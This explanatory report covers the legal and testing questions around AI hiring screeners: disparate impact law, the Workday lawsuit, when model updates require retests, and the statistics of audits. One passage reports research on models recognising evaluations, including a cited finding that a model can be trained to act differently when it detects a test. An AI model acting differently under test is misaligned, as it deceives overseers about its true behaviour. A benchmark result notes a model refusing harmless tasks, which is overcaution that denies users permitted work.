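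The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies issued in 1978, contain the four-fifths rule and accept content, construct or criterion studies as evidence of validity. They don't require an employer to validate a method that has no adverse impact. If a method does have an adverse impact, the employer generally has to validate it, change it or find some other lawful justification. A vendor's study may serve as evidence if the jobs are similar enough. The Guidelines don't accept a test's name, reputation or promotional literature as proof of validity, and this rule applies well to AI vendors.

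The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on 9 June that Title VII's disparate impact provisions, as the EEOC interprets and applies them, are unconstitutional, and that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, had asked for the opinion in February.

According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the Office would instead let employers assume that standard practices such as aptitude tests are legitimate unless someone proves otherwise. Plaintiffs would have to trace a particular gap to a particular practice and identify another method that works equally well. The Office also called the Guidelines' technical validation process "incomprehensible" and far more demanding than Title VII requires.

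Its main concern is that liability based on statistics encourages employers to think about race when they choose staff. This concern has some merit, because an employer afraid of a low impact ratio might quietly adjust scores by race, which the 1991 Act expressly forbids. However, Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected when the agency turned away from disparate impact cases. Epstein Becker Green reports that Kotagal pointed to the growing use of AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". Software makes this objection stronger, because a model can produce a large gap between groups without anyone at the vendor or the employer intending it. A law that dealt only with intent would rarely reach such a case.

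The opinion guides federal agencies, but it does not amend Title VII, and judges don't have to follow it. DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, told its members that the law had not immediately changed. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warned that the opinion did not make it safe for employers to stop monitoring selection tools. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and states have their own laws.

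Federal agencies have nevertheless acted on it. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, cited the June opinion as its reason for issuing an interim final rule that removes references to the Guidelines from its regulations. By October the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Constangy's *The Big Ten* says the agency's agenda lists the rescission as a final rule, which would suggest a shorter process than a proposal open to public comment. The EEOC's version of the Guidelines remains in place until the agency finishes rescinding it.

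If the 1978 rules were rescinded, an employer sued under Title VII would still want a good validation study in its defence, and it could follow the current principles of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology instead. But it would lose a federal text setting out what the agencies accept, and vendors would lose one reason to produce validation evidence.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black and Hispanic candidates scored well. The Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Once candidates have taken the test, the employer may discard the results because of race only if it has a strong basis in evidence that keeping them would make it liable.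 The decision gives employers a good legal reason to look for a fairer tool before they use one, although the Court did not consider software that searches through hundreds of models using data on race.

### California and Illinois

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's rules against discrimination at work, adopted rules on automated decision systems that took effect on 1 October 2025. Employers may not use a system that unlawfully discriminates. The rules do not require them to test for bias, but evidence of testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a claim or defence, as are the test's quality, scope, date and results, and the employer's response. An old summary showing one good average would therefore help an employer less than a recent study of the actual vacancy, and failing to act on a bad result could seriously weaken its defence. Employers must keep the related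 records for four years.

California's privacy agency has its own rules, which apply to larger businesses and to smaller ones that handle a lot of personal data. If a tool replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in hiring, the business must assess the risks to applicants' privacy before starting to use it. If it was already using the tool before 2026, it has until the end of 2027 to do this. From January 2027 it must also notify applicants and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception covers tools used solely to assess whether someone can do the job, as long as the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The business needn't run a particular test to use this exception, but without evidence that the tool works, it can't know whether it qualifies.

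From 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, hiring or promotion, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or other protected characteristics. Employers must also tell people that they use AI for these decisions. They do not have to carry out a bias audit, but because the ban covers effects, an employer that has never compared selection rates between groups risks breaking the law without knowing it.

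An older Illinois law requires employers to explain how an AI system works and get the applicant's consent before using it to analyse a recorded video interview. Employers that rely solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person must also report the race and ethnicity of applicants who do and do not advance. These reports can reveal a gap between racial or ethnic groups, but only after the tool has rejected people.

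### Can an applicant sue the vendor?

*Mobley v. Workday* may determine how much of the legal risk falls on vendors. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and got none of them. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly arrived within hours, and that his résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have revealed his race. Workday denies wrongdoing and maintains that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control whom they reject.

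The federal court in San Francisco rejected the argument that Workday is an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates for employers. But it accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", since they had plausibly delegated to it the job of advancing and rejecting applicants (Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). Judge Rita Lin also dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the disparate impact claims continue. The argument over the Justice Department's opinion matters for cases like this one, because Mobley's federal claims would probably have ended there if the law had recognised only intent.

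In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, a view that two federal appeals courts share. HR Dive reported that Judge Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point before the case ends (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

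On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's civil rights law. She held that a vendor acting for employers is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The plaintiffs say Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, so the law may protect applicants in other states. The ruling makes it unwise for a vendor based in California to leave all the testing to customers.

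On 29 May, however, a magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs' request for Workday's bias tests because attorney-client privilege covered them. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that it had not given the tests to a regulator. Mentioning its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet" did not waive the privilege, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

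A company can thus advertise that it tests for bias and keep the results from the people suing it. However, a defendant that wants to use good results in court will normally have to disclose them, and tests run to decide whether to release a product may not qualify as legal advice at all. A vendor that also sells in the EU will eventually need test records that it can show to regulators there. It would be sensible for such a vendor to keep routine product testing separate from the tests its lawyers commission.

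The magistrate judge also ruled that Workday need not hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to obtain the data on demand. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that Workday's contract makes the customer the owner of the data. Some employers that received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. Employers that use such a tool can therefore expect lawyers to ask them for the records, even if they are not defendants.

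In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let the case proceed as a class action on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday also says there is no evidence that the AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

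These are serious problems for a group claim, because a tool's selection rates can differ greatly between employers, as the pymetrics records showed. Workday also argues, less convincingly, that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. But Workday's software handled over 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, about 13 applications for every offer, so most people will report rejection or silence from any employer, with or without AI. To learn whether the features made a difference, someone would have to compare rejection rates for similar applicants, by group, between employers that used the features and employers that did not.

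No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

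## When does a change require a new assessment?

Most of the laws above concern what a vendor or employer must do before a tool's first use. But an assessment is evidence about one configured system, one job and one kind of applicant, and any of them can change within months. Retesting everything after each small edit would cost too much, and an employer that retests nothing would rely on evidence about a tool it no longer uses. The employer therefore has to work out which evidence each change affects.

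### When the software changes

A company that rents a language model over the internet doesn't control when the model changes. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that providers alter models, safety rules and servers without giving the service a new version number. They cite a set of faults that Anthropic reported in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. They also cite earlier research on GPT-4, in which the share of its code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% in three months of 2023. Much of that fall came from formatting marks that the newer version put around its code, not from worse programming. But a similar change could still leave an applicant without a score if the employer's software can't read the model's reply.

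In a small trial, Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models. One database function passed every test one day and failed a test the next, under the same model name. They suspect a silent update, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain it. More usefully, they found that code for databases and logins stayed stable across models while structured output, the kind other software has to read, often broke, a difference that a single average score would have hidden.

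When the model changes, the employer has to repeat every test it ran on the earlier version's output, including those for repeatability, names, order, cutoffs and instructions hidden in résumés. Differences between groups are especially unlikely to carry over. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 percentage points, Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. The job analysis, the pass criteria and the experts' verdicts on past applications remain valid because they did not come from the model.

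A new prompt calls for nearly the same tests. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that even minor variations in wording can change a model's output. An update to the documents that the system looks up also calls for these tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) notes that such an update can alter behaviour with no visible change to the product's code.

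Validity is harder to re-establish. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. The customer-service centre that hires 400 people a year needed about 18 months to find out whether scores predict performance, so the provider might retire the model before the study ended.

If the centre has kept the applications of the people it hired, it can avoid this problem by running the new version on those applications and correlating the new scores with performance it has already measured. This takes an afternoon, but the data still cover only people who got the job.

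It is tempting to skip this step when the two versions' scores agree closely, but close agreement guarantees surprisingly little. Suppose the old scores correlate at 0.25 with performance, and the old and new scores correlate at 0.95 with each other. The new scores' correlation with performance must then lie within

0.25 × 0.95 ± √((1 − 0.25²)(1 − 0.95²))

which is anywhere from −0.06 to 0.54. The extremes are unlikely, because the small differences between versions would have to be closely related to performance. But when the original correlation is as weak as most hiring tests' are, the centre can't simply assume that the new version has kept it.

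### When the software stays the same

Moving the cutoff doesn't change applicants' scores, so evidence on the scores' repeatability and correlation with performance still holds. However, the selection rates, the impact ratios and the number of good applicants rejected all change. An employer that has stored each applicant's score can recalculate the selection rates and impact ratios in minutes without running the model again. To update the number of good applicants rejected, it needs interviews or expert judgements of applicants who scored between the old and new cutoffs.

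The job can change too. If the online retailer gives its backend engineers an AI assistant that finds most faults by itself, an exercise in finding faults unaided may no longer resemble the work. The grader still scores consistently, but the retailer has to repeat the job analysis, check the exercise against the new task list and eventually compare scores with job performance again. In an invented case from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a tool for targeting job advertisements gets worse at finding software engineers over a year. The supplier traces the decline to a new skill that many qualified people now have but the training data lacked.

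Applicants also adapt to the test. Suppose, as before, that practising the retailer's exercise adds ten points to a score. The ranking is unaffected if nobody has practised or everybody has. It is most distorted when about half have, which could happen a few months after someone posts the exercise online. AI writing tools can cause a more lasting problem. A chatbot that turns strong and weak applications into similar prose removes differences that the screener used to pick up, even when everyone uses one. The screener will still give the same text the same score, so the old reliability results hold, but the employer needs new evidence that high scorers among recent applicants are better than low scorers. It should also check whether scores have started to bunch together.

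A new purpose is the easiest change to overlook. An employer buys a tool to summarise applications, and a busy recruiter starts with the candidates whose summaries sound best. Or the vendor adds a match score beside each summary in a routine update. Earlier evidence that the summaries are accurate still holds, but nobody has tested the tool for ranking candidates, and that use needs a full first assessment. Gray and Rice ask employers to check whether staff rely on a generative tool's outputs beyond their validated use. Employers won't always learn this by asking recruiters, but they can often detect it from logs of which applications recruiters opened and in what order.

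| Change | What to test before relying on the tool again |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a new setting for reasoning or randomness | Stored applications, repeated runs, names, order, hidden instructions and cutoff; then scores of past hires against their performance |
| New prompt, output format or reference documents | The same tests, starting with the part of the output that the edit was meant to change |
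| New software for reading résumé files | The same résumés as PDF, Word and plain text |
| New cutoff | Selection rates, impact ratios and a sample of people between the old and new cutoffs |
| Changed duties or requirements | Job analysis and coverage of the work; later, performance |
| New source of applicants, or widespread use of AI to apply | Recent applications judged by experts; selection rates by group |
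| New country or language | Nearly everything, on local applications |
| Summaries or advice now used to rank or reject | A full first assessment |
| Less human review, or reviewers with less time | How many of the tool's errors reviewers still catch |
| No known change | Stored applications, once a month |

The last row is there for silent updates, which by definition trigger nothing.

### How to be ready for a retest

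An employer can follow this table only if it knows what it was using before. Its record should include the model's exact version, the full prompt, the settings, the cutoff, the number of runs averaged and the date. Chishti and colleagues log a model identifier and a time with every test for this reason. The record should include even settings that sound minor, because they can change the results. In a Google benchmark of simple tasks, lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its consistency score from 80.5% to 63.1%. If the vendor won't disclose its prompt, the employer can at least ask for a configuration number that changes whenever the prompt or any other part of the setup changes.

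The retailer also needs a private test set, which could be 300 past applications with names removed and two engineers' verdicts on each. It shouldn't show them to the vendor, which could tune the product to them, even unintentionally. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of a screening model called JEV on 572 English CVs, advises employers to use real applicant data and to repeat evaluations after model updates. A test set also becomes outdated, so *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and fresh cases. The fixed set shows whether the tool has changed, and the fresh cases show whether it still suits today's applicants.

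*RADE* also proposes a simple measure of drift, the share of cases whose outcome differs between two versions. Suppose the old and new versions each pass 50 of the 300 stored applications, but eight that passed before now fail and eight that failed before now pass. The pass rate is the same, but 16 outcomes (5.3%) have changed. The change may be an improvement, so the engineers should reread those 16 applications before anyone decides.

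The employer should set its reassessment triggers and their limits before it sees any results. A limit of zero changed verdicts would be useless, because a language model's verdicts vary a little between runs of the same version. If 2% of verdicts flip between such runs, about six of the 300 will change by chance, and more than 12 will change in only about 1% of reruns, so a limit of 12 causes few false alarms. If the true rate of changed verdicts were 5%, that limit would catch it about three times in four. Chishti and colleagues say they set their thresholds by intuition, and they list the choice of thresholds as an open problem. An employer can do somewhat better by first running the unchanged tool several times to measure its ordinary variation.

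Someone also needs the authority to act when the tool crosses a limit. In an example from Gray and Rice, an HR team notices that a résumé screener returns fewer candidates from one region after a model update. The team reports this to a committee that can pause the tool and call in the developer.

Monitoring live results can detect changes in the applicants or the vacancy, which rerunning stored applications can't. With 600 applicants and a usual pass rate of one in six, the retailer should expect 100 people to pass, and chance alone will almost always keep the number between 73 and 127. Pass rates for real vacancies vary by more than chance, so the retailer should widen that range to fit its own past results. If the number falls outside the range, the retailer reruns the stored applications. If their scores have also changed, the tool has changed. If they haven't, the applicants or the vacancy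 have more likely changed.

Monitoring takes much longer to reveal a problem that affects one group, because a single vacancy seldom has enough applicants from that group to distinguish a real gap from chance. A name test on the new version could detect bias against Black-sounding names within a day, before it affected anyone.

Finally, the employer needs a fallback in case an update causes problems. In another of the department's hypothetical cases, a supplier finds that fewer women are applying after an update to a tool for reviewing job descriptions, and restores the old version while it looks for the cause. With a rented model, this is possible only until the provider retires the old version. A vendor that uses an open-weight model can keep a copy for as long as it likes, which is a real advantage in this kind of work. If the old version is no longer available, the employer may have to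 use structured interviews or recruiters instead, and should check that it still has enough trained staff to do the screening.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the retailer reruns its tests after an update and finds no failures at all in 210 applications. By "failure" it means something definite, such as a verdict based on a qualification that the applicant never mentioned. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)²¹⁰. The largest rate that would still produce one 5% of the time is

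p = 1 − 0.05^(1/210) = 0.014

So at 95% confidence, the failure rate could be as high as 1.4%, or about 1,400 in every 100,000 applications. A single failure among the 210 would raise the limit to 2.2%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the retailer would need about 3,000 tests with no failures.

The tests are independent only if the retailer can't use one result to predict another. The 210 résumés that Roy and colleagues built aren't independent in this sense, because they are 15 versions of one résumé for each of 14 jobs. The set was designed to find out which qualification changes a score, and it is good for that. It is weaker for estimating how often a screener fails on real people, since a model that handles one version of a nurse's résumé will probably handle the other 14. The whole set could miss a fault that appears only with career breaks or foreign degrees.

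Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent tests a set is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of tests, m the number of versions in each family and ρ the correlation between results within a family. Nobody has published ρ for résumés. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports values between 0.09 and 0.20 for close variants of simple puzzles. The table applies these values to a clean result on 14 families of 15 versions each.

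| Correlation within a family | Independent tests the 210 are worth | Failure rate still possible | Failures per 100,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 1.4% | 1,400 |
| 0.09 | 93 | 3.2% | 3,200 |
| 0.20 | 55 | 5.3% | 5,300 |
| 1 | 14 | 19% | 19,000 |

Running each résumé 20 times would give 4,200 results but add no new applicants. It would only show how consistent the tool is on the applicants already tested. Gao and colleagues dealt with the same problem by treating the four pairs of profiles they created for each vacancy as one cluster. A retest on applications from 210 different people is far more informative than one on 15 versions of applications from 14 people.

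### Do better models need less testing?

Employers still have reason to assess models that have improved a lot, because high scores on a single try can hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam*, the Google benchmark mentioned above, contains 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks are grouped into 136 families of four close variants, and 18 models attempted each task six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of tasks correctly on a single try, but they solved an average of only 86% of families when that required getting all four variants right on four tries each.

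The 86% figure does not predict how models will perform in hiring. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed while they were building the set, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% by the strict measure. The strict measure also produces lower scores because it requires 16 correct answers in a row. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right for only about 60% of families. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular tasks.

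An employer that averages several runs will remove only some of a model's errors, because the errors cluster on particular tasks. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model got wrong all six times. Different models also tended to fail the same tasks. In one task family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so a second model that checks the first may miss the same mistake.

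The benchmark also shows that a headline score reveals little about consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind when consistency was required, partly because it refused some harmless tasks. An employer choosing between two screeners with similar accuracy should therefore compare them over repeated runs and small variations.

Better models justify less testing of some things. A strong current model rarely misreads a plainly written résumé, and a few hundred applications are enough to confirm that. Other tests don't get smaller, and measuring rarer failures takes more cases. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Group differences haven't followed capability in a simple way either, and some have reversed between generations of models. Even a model that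 reads résumés perfectly can't make an irrelevant job requirement predict performance. An employer with a better model can do less testing of whether it reads correctly and more of whether its scores are useful and fair. If the employer also gives the model more authority because it is better, each remaining error does more harm.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A retest is informative only if the model treats test applications as it treats real ones. Models can increasingly tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37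 open models and linked the ability mainly to training in following instructions, and less to size.

Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise a test when asked, not whether they act on that recognition unasked. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment showing that a model can be trained to behave differently when it recognises a test. It also cites a finding that reasoning models' behaviour hardly changes when they state that they are being tested. Still, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

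Hiring tools are less exposed to this problem than that case suggests. Evaluators of dangerous behaviour have to invent scenarios, such as a chance to sabotage a company, which tend to look staged. An employer can run last year's real applications through the live system with the usual prompt, so nothing in the input marks them as a test. The exception is a name test that shows the model the variants side by side, which the models tested by Vohra and Ravikiran usually recognised. Submitting each variant separately among ordinary applications largely avoids this, and the employer can compare the results with live selection rates as that data accumulates.

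### What regulators count as a new system

*Article 43* of the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". *Recital 128* gives two cases: a change that may affect compliance, such as new software architecture, and a change of intended purpose. A summariser therefore becomes a new system if its vendor starts selling it for ranking. An employer that changes the purpose can take on the provider's duties, as datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains.

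Under the Act, if a system keeps learning after its sale, the changes don't count as a substantial modification as long as the provider determined them beforehand and covered them in its first assessment. It is less clear whether replacing the language model inside a screener counts. The replacement isn't a result of the old model's learning, but the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment, so a vendor could argue that it had planned the swap. Guidelines on the question were still in preparation in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

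Orrick explains that the Act's hiring rules, which start in December 2027, will apply to a system already on the EU market before then only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* describes the test as "significant design changes", which may not be the same. This gives vendors a reason to sell early, and then to leave a flawed tool alone or call each change minor. But tools built on rented models have to change when those models are retired. If replacing the model counts as a substantial modification, many of these tools will lose the exemption within a year or two.

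American medical device rules cover planned changes in more detail. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes each intended change, its tests and pass criteria, and the risks it might create. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if they pass the tests and the device keeps its intended use. The manufacturer must submit any other significant change to the FDA.

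An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 together with a plan for future modifications. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol that states how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and how the manufacturer will test the changes the protocol covers.

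Hiring has no regulator to approve such a plan, but a vendor and an employer could attach one to their contract. The plan might let the vendor switch to a newer version of the same model if no more than 12 of the employer's 300 stored verdicts change and the name test shows no new gap. A switch to another company's model would need the employer's consent. The vendor can commit to the tests that any new model must pass, even though it can't describe that model in advance. Agreeing on the tests beforehand is stricter than letting the vendor decide afterwards whether a change was substantial, and it avoids an argument over every update.

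A fixed yearly audit, as in New York City, is another way to avoid arguing over whether a change is significant, and an inspector can easily check the date. But the date doesn't depend on whether the tool has changed. An employer that never changes its screener pays for the same audit as one that replaces the model in February, and the second employer can rely on January's results for another 11 months. The British guide suggests bias audits every six months, at major updates, or both, which is better if the employer does both. The scheduled audits then catch slow changes that nobody reported, and the audits at updates catch sudden ones before they affect many applicants.
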